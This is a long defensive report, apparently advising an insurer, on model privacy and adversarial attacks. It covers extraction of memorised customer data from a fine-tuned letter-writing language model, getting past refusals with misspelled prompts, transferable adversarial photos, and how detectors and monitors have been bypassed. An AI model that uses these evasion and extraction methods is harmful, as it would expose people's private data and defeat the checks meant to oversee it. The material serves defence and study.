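Automatic removal always misses some details. Phone numbers follow a pattern that software can search for, but names don't, and Szep and colleagues combined pattern searches, a language model and manual checks to find them. If each of the 20,000 letters contains six identifiers and the insurer's tool catches 99 per cent of them, 1,200 remain. An account of an accident can also identify someone without naming them, for example by describing the only bakery van to have hit the town hall. *The Privacy-Hallucination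 Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which simple anonymisation gave too little protection.

Removing duplicates takes little effort, and the e-mail experiment suggests that it helps a lot, since the models output about twice as many of the numbers that appeared five times in their training data as of those that appeared once. The hospital study found a weaker link, with repetition explaining less than a quarter of the variation in how often models output names. Deleting identical letters would also miss a phone number that one customer put at the bottom of eight different letters, so the insurer should look for repeated details as well as repeated documents.

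### Limiting what users can see and ask

Less precise outputs work well against attacks that depend on confidence scores. In the face experiment, rounding the scores to the nearest 0.05 stopped the attack from producing a recognisable face, and rounding to 0.1 stopped it from producing any image. Fredrikson and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could adapt to the rounding. The insurer can go further and show claimants only the photo classifier's label.

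Rounding protects the letter-writing model much less, because the text it writes can reveal training data. The insurer should still hide the model's scores, which help an attacker recognise memorised details. It can also compare each draft with the case file and hold back any letter that contains a name, phone number or policy number not in the file. This check won't catch a letter that retells an accident from the training data without those details.

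Query limits also help more with the photo classifier. An attacker who sees only scores has to estimate the effect of each pixel, which took the face researchers about two queries per pixel at every step. A picture of about 10,000 pixels therefore needs roughly 20,000 queries a step, and a face from the simplest recogniser needs more than 100,000 in total. At 1,000 queries a day, that attack would take almost four months. The researchers estimated that attacks on the more complex models would take 50 to 80 days even without a limit.

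A limit of 1,000 queries a day on the letter-writing model would still let an attacker try 1,000 customers a day, because one attempt per phone number was enough in the e-mail experiment. It would be more effective to let only claims staff use the model, and to let each of them draft letters only for the customers whose cases they handle.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the result of training. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. A training process M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

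P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

and if the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) sets the limit, and a smaller ε means more privacy. The number δ (delta) is roughly the chance that the limit fails, so it should be tiny.

To meet this condition, the training program limits how much any one record can change the model's weights, then adds enough random noise to hide a change of that size. The model still learns patterns shared by thousands of letters, but the noise mostly hides details from any single letter.

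Suppose an attacker thinks it equally likely that a certain letter was or was not in the training data. If δ is close to zero, the trained model can multiply those even odds by at most e^ε, so the attacker's certainty can't exceed e^ε/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 1 this is 2.72/3.72, or 73 per cent. The limit is lower for an attacker who starts with less reason to suspect that the letter was used:

| ε | e^ε | Maximum certainty, starting from 50% | Maximum certainty, starting from 1 in 1,000 |
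|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88% | 0.73% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 75% |

At ε = 8, the privacy guarantee barely limits an attacker who starts at even odds. However, these figures are upper limits for the best possible attack, and real attacks usually do much worse. In the hospital study, private fine-tuning reduced the average number of names the model completed when given a first letter. The number fell from about 46 to 27, close to the 25 that the original model had guessed. The quality of the follow-up plans, measured by similarity to the real plans, fell only slightly, from 0.719 to 0.701.

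Szep and colleagues conclude that differential privacy protected larger models less well. In the test without first letters, their 8-billion-weight model completed 13 names after fine-tuning with differential privacy and 8 after ordinary fine-tuning. But the model also completed 13 before any fine-tuning, so these results are weak evidence that it memorised anything during private fine-tuning.

### What it costs in accuracy

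*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* also tested differential privacy and found that it stopped the warfarin attack at ε of 1 or less. But in simulated trials, dosing models with ε of 5 or less raised patients' risk of death and other serious harm to as much as 1.26 times the risk under ordinary fixed dosing. A hospital would do better to restrict access to an accurate model than to publish a differentially private one.

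Google's VaultGemma shows the cost for a whole language model. It has 1 billion weights, and Google trained it privately from the start, with ε of at most 2. *VaultGemma* (2025) compares it with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and GPT-2, an ordinary model from 2019 with 1.5 billion weights:

| Test (score in per cent) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
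| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible ending | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma's older design and training method may also explain some of its gap with Gemma 3. VaultGemma scores lower but appears to have memorised very little. Google tested it on about a million training passages with the 50-token method and found no memorised text, even counting near matches. Every ordinary Gemma model Google tested had memorised some.

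The insurer doesn't need to train a model from scratch, so the accuracy lost through private fine-tuning matters more to it. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights on 20,355 Wikipedia articles, about as many as the insurer has letters. They then prompted it to write articles on AI topics that were new to it and checked the claims. Without differential privacy, 37.7 per cent of the claims were correct, compared with 33.8 per cent at ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent at ε = 8. The original model scored 32.9 per cent, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 added no measurable knowledge of these topics. The private models also produced false statements where they lacked knowledge, rather than leaving gaps.

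This weakness matters less for a model that drafts letters using facts from the case file. The insurer wants the model to learn a style that recurs in thousands of letters without memorizing who was involved in each crash. Private fine-tuning suits that aim, provided that staff supply the policy terms with each request and check the drafts for invented facts.

### Checking a privacy claim

A supplier may advertise its model as "differentially private" without giving enough detail to judge the claim. Near and Darais (2023) warned in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for NIST, that two guarantees with the same ε are not directly comparable if they have different values of δ or protect different units. The unit is whatever counts as one record, which for VaultGemma is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A repeated sequence counts as a separate record each time it appears.

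At the insurer, the unit could be a letter or a customer. If ε is 1 for each letter, a customer with eight letters in the training data has a combined ε of up to 8. An attacker trying to find out whether the model was trained on that customer's letters could then be 99.97 per cent certain, compared with 73 per cent at an ε of 1. The insurer should either set the limit per customer or train on only one letter from each.

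The buyer also needs to know which stage of training the guarantee covers. *VaultGemma* warns that private fine-tuning leaves the original model's training data unprotected. If the insurer used private fine-tuning on its downloaded model, the guarantee would cover its own customers but not the people in the developer's training text. The 2023 draft adds that a breach of the raw data cancels the guarantee, so a private model does not protect letters stored in an unsecured folder.

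Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) completed the final version of NIST's guidelines in March 2025. The guidelines do not certify products, but they should help a buyer question claims such as NIST's example of a vendor who promises that nobody could ever re-identify a person in a database. Gary Howarth, one of the authors, notes that small groups stand out more and may need more noise. If only three of the insurer's customers write in Welsh, a setting that hides one customer among thousands may not hide the language those three share.

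### Testing for leaks before release

Canaries let an organisation measure memorisation without risking a real person's details. Before training, the insurer could add 50 invented letters, each with a random six-digit claim number. After training, staff give the model the text before each number and compare its score for the planted number with its scores for 999 other random numbers. If the model has memorised nothing, each planted number has a one-in-1,000 chance of scoring highest, so even one such result among the 50 would be unusual. Ten would mean the model was memorising details that appear in only one letter. Planting some canaries several times would show how much repetition increases memorisation.

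Staff should also test whether the model reveals real details, using the method from the hospital study. They prompt the model many times with the beginning of a real letter and count the correct names, phone numbers and policy numbers in its continuations. They need to run the same test on the original downloaded model, before fine-tuning, or they will mistake lucky guesses for leaks. Szep and colleagues treat the result of this kind of test as roughly the minimum leakage, because more elaborate prompts can recover more. If the test finds leaks, the insurer can remove more identifiers or duplicates from the data and fine-tune the original model again.

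A different set of canaries can reveal theft from the letter archive. The insurer could file a few invented letters that contain e-mail addresses nobody uses, and leave these letters out of the training data. A message to one of those addresses would mean someone had got into the archive, since the model could not have learned the address.

### Signs of an attack in the query log

Once a model is in use, the log of prompts and answers is the main place to look for an attack. Signs of extraction may include prompts that stop in the middle of a customer's address, requests to continue a text word for word, or one employee asking about dozens of customers whose cases are assigned to colleagues. Hundreds of slightly misspelled versions of one request suggest that someone is trying to get past a refusal, the method Ahmed and colleagues used. With the photo classifier, the sign would be thousands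 of nearly identical images whose scores for one label gradually rise, which is also relevant to detecting adversarial inputs.

A careful attacker may leave none of these signs. One prompt about one customer looks like ordinary work, and if the answer contains a different customer's phone number, only checking the answer will reveal the leak. The log also fills up with personal details, so the insurer should restrict access to it and delete old entries on a schedule.

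None of this monitoring works on a stolen copy. A thief who runs the letter writer on another computer can send it millions of prompts and see every score at full precision, with no query limit, no check on the drafts and no log that the insurer can read. The thief may also need to steal only a small file. Many organisations fine-tune with LoRA, a method used in both the e-mail and hospital studies, which can store the changes to a model separately from the original. Anyone can download the insurer's original model, so a thief would need only the file of changes to rebuild the letter writer.

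The insurer should therefore guard that file as if it contained the letters, whether or not the law treats a model as personal data. A record of who copied the file may be the only trace of a theft. Once the file is stolen, only what the insurer did before and during training can protect the customers.

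## How can adversarial inputs be resisted and noticed in use?

An attacker can use a stolen copy of the model to prepare adversarial inputs, but doesn't need one. The insurer can't close the channel these inputs arrive through, because customers need it to send photos. Developers can train a classifier to resist small alterations, though this usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Detectors catch some attacks, but researchers have repeatedly designed attacks that evade them. The insurer's most dependable protection is probably to have a person check large claims before paying them.

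### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose a simple model scores a photo by multiplying each of 1,000 features by a weight and adding up the results. Every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02, and a total above zero means "write-off". An attacker who can change each feature by at most 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, raises every feature with a positive weight and lowers every feature with a negative one. Each change adds 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 to the score, so all 1,000 changes together add 1.0. A photo that scored −0.5 now scores +0.5, and the model labels it a write-off.

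Random changes of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.03, because most of them cancel out. This is why a classifier can handle a grainy photo and still fail on an adversarial one that looks clean.

More features make the attack easier. A small photo of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 colour values. If the weights stayed the same size, an attacker could move the score by 1.0 by changing one value in twelve, each by one brightness level out of 255. A neural network is more complicated than a simple sum, but it behaves much like one when the changes are small enough.

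### Training against the worst case

In general, the attacker looks for the change δ that makes the model's error as large as possible without exceeding a limit ε:

max L(θ, x + δ, y), where no value in δ is larger than ε.

Here x is the photo, y is its correct label, θ is the model's weights and L is the loss function that measures the error. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro instead define the problem as finding the smallest change that alters the answer.

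Adversarial training chooses the weights that keep this worst case as small as possible, on average over the training photos:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, credits Madry and colleagues with this formulation. In practice, the training program takes a photo of a scratched door and alters it in several small steps, each of which increases the model's error. After each step, it trims any change that exceeds the limit. It then trains the model on the altered photo with the correct label, "minor", and moves on to the next photo.

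Training with ten steps per photo takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. The program only approximates the worst case, so an attacker with a better search may still fool the finished model. Vassilev and colleagues note that stronger attacks during training produce more resilient models.

### How robust the best models are

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attack methods. An ordinary classifier on its list gets 94.78 per cent of normal pictures right and none of the attacked ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from the leaderboard with ordinary models to measure how much accuracy the robust models lose.

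The table shows a leading robust model for each of three image datasets. The first two rows of scores come from RobustBench and the third from Bunzel. The last column gives Bunzel's average for all robust models that have an ordinary counterpart of identical design.

| Pictures | Limit on each colour value | Correct on normal pictures | Correct under attack | Average accuracy given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
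| CIFAR-10, 10 categories | 8 levels of 255 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, 100 categories | 8 levels of 255 | 75.2% | 42.7% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 4 levels of 255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

The CIFAR-10 leaderboard may understate how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust. Its best robust model scores only about one point below the ordinary one, but the robust model is a much larger network trained on 300 million extra synthetic pictures, and Bunzel puts the best ordinary model at 99.5 per cent. Robust models have improved since Madry and colleagues' 2018 model, which scores 44 per cent under attack. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the scores may not reflect the latest methods.

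If adversarial training lowered the accuracy of the insurer's photo classifier by 8.5 percentage points, the classifier would misjudge 850 more photos in every 10,000. If one photo in 1,000 is adversarial, only ten of those 10,000 are attacks, so adversarial training would cause far more mistakes than it could prevent, although a single fraudulent write-off costs more than a typical mistake. The accuracy loss may be smaller with only three categories, so the insurer should train one version with adversarial training and one without, and compare them on its own test photos.

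Another option is to mix the scores of an ordinary classifier and a robust one. One such hybrid on RobustBench correctly classifies 95.2 per cent of normal CIFAR-10 pictures and 69.7 per cent of attacked ones.

These figures apply only to changes within the stated limit. A sticker changes a few hundred pixels by far more than eight levels, and a model trained against faint changes across the whole image may have little resistance to it. *Auto-ART* describes an experiment in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When they counted only the worst result across all the attacks, the models did worse than random guessing.

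### What random smoothing guarantees

Randomized smoothing, unlike adversarial training, offers proof that an attack will fail, but only for a limited set of changes. The insurer's computer would make, say, 1,000 copies of a photo, add different random noise to each, classify them all and return the most common label. An attacker's small alteration can shift the label counts only slightly, because the noise already masks most of its effect.

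If σ is the strength of the noise and p is a cautious estimate of the share of copies that receive the winning label, the label cannot change for any alteration smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. To measure an alteration, one squares the change to each colour value, adds the squares and takes the square root, with brightness running from 0 to 1.

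An alteration of size 0.32, spread evenly over the 150,000 values in a small photo, changes each value by about a fifth of one brightness level. A 20-by-20-pixel sticker that changes each value it covers by half the brightness scale is an alteration of size about 17, more than 50 times the limit, so the guarantee would not cover it.

The guarantee also has a small chance of error, because p is estimated from a sample of noisy copies. It covers only whether the label stays the same, so a certified label can still be wrong. Vassilev and colleagues add that smoothing certifies only some inputs and lowers accuracy. Formal verification, which proves mathematically how a network will behave, avoids the sampling but takes too much computation for most large networks.

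Another kind of smoothing works better against stickers. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) describes malware detectors that split a program into chunks, classify each one separately and take a vote. The insurer could do the same with a photo split into 49 tiles. If 36 tiles vote "minor" and 13 vote "write-off", a sticker that touches at most four tiles can only narrow the vote to 32 against 17. But the votes will be less accurate than a judgement of the whole car, because a tile may show only a headlight.

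### Tests on signs and malware

Altered physical objects can also fool a classifier. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested altered traffic signs printed on A4 paper and photographed from different distances and angles. The signs fooled a model the researchers had full access to close to 80 per cent of the time, and some also fooled other models. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a 97 per cent success rate against the sign readers in production cars.

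A dishonest claimant would have an easier job than these researchers, who had to make a traffic sign fool a camera in a moving car. The claimant can choose the light, distance and angle, take 50 photos and send the best one.

Malware detectors show better how well defences last, because their developers face real attackers who keep changing their malware. Ponte and colleagues trained 30 Windows malware detectors on the same data, then tested them on programs collected five years later and on malware altered to different degrees. Detectors that used features chosen by experts, such as the functions a program imports, generally handled both the newer programs and the altered malware better than neural networks that read the raw file, most of which did well only right after deployment.

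A similar approach might help the insurer. The claimant controls every pixel of a photo, but has much less control over the car's age, its market value or a garage's repair estimate. A classifier that also used these facts would be harder to fool with a photo alone.

Defences that work on one kind of data do not always work on another. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) finds that adversarial training designed for attacks on images works less well for malware. A supplier's good score on public pictures is therefore weak evidence of how well its defences will work on photos of damaged cars.

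### What secrecy adds, and why attacks transfer

Good data security makes AI systems harder to attack. Keeping the photo classifier's weights and confidence scores private gives the attacker less information, and protecting the training photos makes it harder to build a good substitute model. Even a partial leak can help an attacker. For a malware detection experiment in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) assumed that an attacker knew a tenth of the victim's training samples and used them to build a substitute.

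Secrecy can't fully prevent the attack, because inputs made to fool one model often fool another, an effect called transfer. Vassilev and colleagues cite evidence that different models learn similar boundaries between categories, and that transfer depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the attacker's substitute model is. If the insurer built its photo classifier from a public image model, an attacker can start from the same one.

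Transfer also affects language models that read images, which insurers may use for claims. *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) describes fine-tuning such a model to classify car damage and locate it on the car. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used open models to create altered images that misled ten leading commercial models 77.1 per cent of the time on average.

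An attack's success against a known model is a poor guide to whether it will transfer to another, though. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 54 teams attacked models that answer questions about driving scenes. The second phase added a model that the teams could not see. The team that had led the first phase finished fifth, and the team in 18th place rose to second. The insurer therefore can't judge its exposure from one test against one attack. It should ask testers to try photos prepared on several other models, without giving them access to its own model.

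### Checking inputs for signs of an attack

An input check examines a photo before the classifier does, or at the same time. It may measure sharpness, look for statistical patterns rare in normal photos, or use a second network trained to recognise altered ones. *AD²* (2026) compares detectors of all three kinds on images from a simulated self-driving car, and scores them by the share of attacks they catch and their false-positive rate. A simpler check is to shrink or blur the photo slightly and classify it again. Real damage usually gets the same label both times, but a finely tuned alteration may stop working, which changes the label.

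Comparing two classifiers can expose a trojan planted by one contractor. It also catches some adversarial photos, especially if the classifiers have different designs, but it works less well against these than against trojans because a photo made to fool one model can fool the other in the same way.

The insurer can also look for runs of similar queries. The program stores a short numerical fingerprint of each upload, designed so that similar pictures have similar fingerprints, and raises an alarm when too many close matches arrive. An ordinary claimant might send ten photos of a car, but an attacker who works from the classifier's answers may need several hundred versions of one photo, even with an efficient method. The program should compare uploads across all accounts, because an attacker could spread the versions over 50 accounts.

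This check fails against an attacker who prepares the photo on a substitute model and uploads it once. But the insurer can make repeated attempts impractical by not showing the classifier's label. If claimants learn only the final decision, two days later, an attacker would need a new claim for every attempt.

Many detectors seemed effective until someone attacked them directly. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detection methods, and Tramèr and colleagues later got around 13 defences with attacks designed for each one. Vassilev and colleagues cite both results, along with work showing that detecting adversarial inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly. *Auto-ART* reports that when the developers of AutoAttack retested more than 50 defended models, most were over ten percentage points less robust than their creators had stated.

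Evaluations in 2025 and 2026 still find that models are less robust under stronger or more varied attacks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) retested robust ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 pictures. One model's accuracy was 48.4 per cent under a common attack and 42.4 per cent under AutoAttack.

A weak detector is still useful against people who do not know it is there. The insurer should ask a vendor whether the testers knew how the detector worked and tried to bypass it. If they did not, the detector's advertised detection rate applies only to careless attackers.

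### What to log

Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that sent uncertain cases to security analysts. Among 4,600 of these cases, Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring rather than calculated changes to pixels. Staff can learn how often such attacks occur and how they are made only if the system stores its inputs.

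NSA and its partners recommend monitoring a system's inputs and outputs, but they leave the choice of records and retention periods to each organisation. The following would be a reasonable starting point for the photo classifier:

| Record | What it is for | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| The original upload and its hash | Repeating the classification exactly | As long as the claim can be reopened |
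| Claim number, account, time and upload route | Finding connected claims | As long as the claim can be reopened |
| Model version, all scores, label and alarms | Explaining the decision | As long as the claim can be reopened |
| The claims handler's own label and the final payment | Measuring errors and losses | As long as the claim can be reopened |
| Fingerprint of the photo | Finding runs of similar uploads | At least six months |
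| Weekly totals without personal details | Comparing seasons and years | Several years |

The program has to save the uploaded photo before resizing or compressing it, since either step may destroy the alteration. The log should include all the confidence scores, even though claimants never see them. An attacker who could read the log would learn as much as if the scores were published, so the insurer has to limit access to it. The letter writer needs a similar log, which also helps staff spot attempts to extract customers' data.

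### Drift or attack?

Data drift is a change over time in the inputs a model receives. New car designs, better phone cameras and a wet winter can all make the insurer's photos less like those the classifier learned from.

The rule that slow changes suggest drift and abrupt ones suggest an attack is a useful first guess but not a reliable test. NSA and its partners themselves list a switch from miles to kilometres as a cause of drift, and that change would be abrupt. A hailstorm could also double the number of badly damaged cars in a day. But a patient fraudster may cause no visible change.

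Suppose the insurer classifies 1,000 photos a week and normally labels 6 per cent of them write-offs. It should expect about 60 write-offs a week, with a standard deviation of about 7.5. A week with 90 would be four standard deviations above normal and worth investigating. Five fraudulent write-offs would raise the expected count only to about 65, which is within ordinary variation. Weekly totals can therefore reveal a large campaign or a broken camera app, but not a handful of altered photos.

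When a total jumps, staff should check where the extra cases come from. A storm affects many unconnected customers in one region, and weather reports and garages will confirm it. A software fault usually begins with a particular update. Fraud is more likely to cluster around a few accounts, addresses or repair shops. Staff can also have assessors label a random sample of recent photos without seeing the classifier's answers. If errors have increased in every category, drift is a more likely cause than an attack, but if nearly all the errors are minor damage classified as write-offs, someone may be exploiting the classifier.

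Software can also measure drift one input at a time. One method that Yang and colleagues tested converts each input into a short list of numbers and measures its distance from the centre of each category. If that distance is unusual compared with the training examples in every category, the input is probably unlike anything the model has learned. In their set-up, a human analyst examines the inputs that have drifted most, so an attacker has to fool the classifier and also stay off the analyst's list. They found that some attacks that fooled the classifier did not work well on the drift detector. Attackers may adapt to this, and *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (2026) tests alterations designed to keep drift measures low.

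The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model on recent data, but that doesn't make it resistant to attack. *REPLICANT* (2026) measured both over three years of malware:

| Method | Detection over time (out of 100) | Success rate of attackers with full access |
|---|---|---|
| Updating with new samples | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Adversarial training only | 29.5 | Near zero |
| Adversarial training, then ordinary updates | Better than adversarial training alone | 19.4% |
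| The study's own method, which keeps up both | 49.0 | 0.6% |

The insurer's photos probably change more slowly than malware. If the insurer uses adversarial training, though, it should still include altered photos in every retraining. It should also repeat the attack tests before the new version goes into use, because a robustness score from last year's classifier is little evidence of how well this year's will resist attacks.

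### When a person should look

Many systems send a case to a person when the model's confidence is low. This helps with unclear photos and crude tampering, but Cavallaro and De Cristofaro point out that some attackers aim for high-confidence errors instead of the smallest possible change. An altered photo could score 0.99 for "write-off", so it would not be sent to a person for review.

A dishonest claimant would almost never alter a photo to make a wrecked car look scratched, so the insurer can focus its checks on write-offs. If a claims handler checks every write-off before payment, about 60 photos a week, this covers the most profitable target however the attacker made the photo. Changes too faint to notice will not fool a person looking at a scratched door. The handler should record a judgement before seeing the classifier's label, because someone who sees the label first may just agree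 with it.

A claimant might aim for "severe" instead to avoid this check. The insurer should therefore also review photos that set off an alarm or that two classifiers label differently, claims with a large payout relative to the car's value, and a random sample of the rest. Only the random sample lets the insurer estimate how many attacks the other checks miss.

A well-made fake or a photo of someone else's wreck can still fool a claims handler. For expensive claims, the insurer needs evidence that does not come from the claimant, such as an inspection by a garage the insurer chose. When an inspection shows that a photo was adversarial, staff should add the original file to the test set and try it on every later version of the classifier.

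## What do staff know about these attacks, and does training help?

Many of the checks described so far work only if a person notices something odd, such as a batch of strange labels or a letter containing a stranger's phone number. Interviews and surveys published between 2020 and 2023 found that many people who build or protect AI models knew little about adversarial, inversion and trojan attacks, and few had done anything to stop them. There is little newer evidence. People who know more about the attacks report taking more precautions, but none of the studies tested whether a course helps people spot them.

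### What practitioners knew, 2020 to 2023

Microsoft staff carried out the first of these studies. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organisations, most of them in sensitive fields such as security, health care and government. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of machine-learning models and to the person responsible for security, who in some organisations were the same person. All 28 called the security of AI important, but only five had a working knowledge of attacks on models, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their models and said they lacked the tools. (The paper's introduction says 25 of 28, apparently by counting the three that gave no usable answer.)

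Ten organisations said poisoning was the attack that would hurt them most, and six said theft of the model. Four chose inversion, four chose backdoors, and only two chose ordinary adversarial examples. Many security analysts also assumed that popular machine-learning libraries were already hardened against such attacks, because they expected that of software from large companies.

Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) surveyed individuals through an online questionnaire from July to October 2020 for *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*. Of the 1,471 people who opened the link, 94 finished, and 83 remained after the researchers removed students. The original paper gives the sample as 83, although one later paper gives it as 72. About a quarter of the 83 had never heard of any of four attacks (inversion, impersonation, poisoning and evasion), even though the questionnaire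 briefly explained each one in case people knew it by another name.

Almost two thirds of respondents rated securing their models as important or very important, but these people knew no more about the subject than the rest. A higher degree made no measurable difference either. Awareness correlated moderately with years of work in machine learning (0.36). Only 30 per cent had learned about the subject at university, while nearly three quarters had learned about it through practice.

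In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. They asked each person to draw a machine-learning project and mark where an attacker might strike. Five of the 15 did not mention attacks on the model until the interviewers raised them. Seven doubted that anyone would have the motive or ability to carry one out.

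A larger survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), asked 139 practitioners about attacks they had already suffered. Twenty-four said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems, but only five of them described an attack on machine learning. Three of these were evasion attacks and two were poisoning. Two of the evasion cases involved self-driving cars, and the respondents doubted that anyone had acted on purpose. Of the other replies, six described data breaches, four described ordinary attacks such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency, and nine were too vague to classify.

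One of the poisoning cases resembles the insurer's situation. Employees of a partner company, hired to label training data, felt that automation threatened their jobs and stalled or sabotaged the work. The insurer's precautions against a bribed clerk would also help in this case, but a manager who looks only for fraud might not consider resentment as a motive.

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, asked why so few companies had defences. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers hired through the freelancing site Upwork with an advertisement that did not mention security. Nearly half did not know that attacks on models existed, and only one had ever put a defence in place. None monitored a model in use for such attacks. The reasons included short deadlines, cost, reluctance to give up accuracy, and a lack of ready-made tools they knew about.

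### Where the five studies agree

Practitioners often mix up attacks on models with ordinary security problems. One practitioner Bieringer's team interviewed began by discussing evasion and ended up talking about access keys. Another took "backdoor" to mean a malicious software module rather than a trojan in the weights. An engineer in the study by Mink and colleagues believed that an attacker would need deep access to the company's internal systems to make an adversarial input, although the company let outsiders query its models directly.

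If the insurer's staff wrongly think that every attack starts with a break-in, they will protect the server and pay little attention to the upload page. They may also trust the security team to stop inversion, even though the person extracting customers' details could be an employee with a valid password.

Before naming any attack, Grosse and colleagues asked respondents for the most pressing security challenges in AI. Respondents raised ordinary security problems 35 times and attacks on machine learning 21 times. That order of priorities is reasonable, because criminals so often choose stolen passwords and malware over more elaborate methods.

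The second shared finding is that practitioners think about whole pipelines, while researchers usually attack one model at a time. Eleven of the 15 people in the drawing study presented their project as a sequence of steps, and six described several models or pipelines working together. At the insurer, a photo passes through the upload page, a program that resizes it, the classifier, the payment rules and sometimes a claims handler. Even if an attack fools the classifier nine times in ten in an experiment, the insurer cannot work out from that how often a false claim would get paid, because the other steps also affect the outcome.

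But staff who think in terms of pipelines may not know their own pipeline well. Mink's team found data scientists who did not know how their data was collected, and an engineer who did not know what the models did with the data. Such gaps make a trojan harder to catch, because the person who receives complaints about odd write-offs may never have met the person who manages the labelling contractor.

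Responsibility is similarly unclear. Boenisch and colleagues found companies of all sizes where nobody was responsible for model security. Several of Mink's interviewees assumed it was a job for the security team, the IT department or a web developer, whether or not those people knew anything about machine learning.

It is unclear how far these results apply to other companies. Boenisch's respondents were unpaid volunteers who knew that the questionnaire was about security, so they were probably better informed than average. Some people Grosse's team approached declined because they felt they knew too little or thought the subject irrelevant, which would also bias the sample towards better-informed people. However, two multinational companies refused to take part in Bieringer's interviews after assessing the risks, and their staff may have known more than people at start-ups. Mink's recruitment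 avoided the bias towards better-informed people, but the 21 freelancers do not represent the whole profession, and the researchers did not claim that they did.

Stated concern is also an unreliable measure of understanding. Grosse's team included a made-up attack in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Overall, respondents rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern.

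### What has changed since

The five studies cover a period before most companies used large language models. Practitioners today are much more likely to have read about attacks on AI, but it is hard to say how much more they know. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) describes awareness as generally low but still relies on the 2021 survey, so even recent papers may report old evidence.

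Some people now attack AI models for a living. In 2020 Kumar's team described Facebook as the first company with an AI red team and the practice as unexplored elsewhere. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) interviewed people who do this work on language models. Most had been doing it for only one or two years, and they understood the job differently depending on their training. Those who had studied language processing tended to see it as a familiar classification task, while another participant saw it as a hard problem of exploration. An organisation that hires such a specialist should therefore ask which attacks the person has tested for, because someone skilled at provoking forbidden answers may never have examined a training set.

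Security staff, a separate group, may not know much about models even now. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) studied people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for intruders. The researchers first let participants name their own worries about using language models at work. They then presented five risks with definitions, including invented information and a gradual decline in a model's performance, because they thought security experts might not have these in mind. This precaution reflects the researchers' expectations and does not measure what participants knew.

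None of these newer studies repeats the questions asked between 2020 and 2022, so they cannot show whether the share of practitioners who have never heard of the attacks has fallen much from a quarter. Repeating Boenisch's questionnaire with a paid sample and a neutral invitation would be a cheap way to measure any change.

### Twelve professionals

In February 2026, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. They reported that people with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no difference. The data do not show which staff most need training, or that an employer should send its data scientists on a security course.

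The researchers recruited the 12 participants through posters at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a message board for graduates of their university, and paid each $5 for a ten-minute questionnaire. Five of the 12 had come across a security weakness in a machine-learning project. Seven kept up with new threats, mostly through social media and other online sources. Eight had worked with neural networks. Of those eight, five chose poisoning as the most plausible attack on neural networks, two chose altered inputs and one chose extracting information from the model.

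The researchers measured concern with one question about how relevant security is to machine learning, with answers from "extremely relevant" to "not relevant". They then used Fisher's exact test to check whether people's answers were linked to their backgrounds. The test gives a p-value, the chance of seeing a pattern at least as uneven as the real one if background made no difference. Researchers usually look for a p-value below 0.05.

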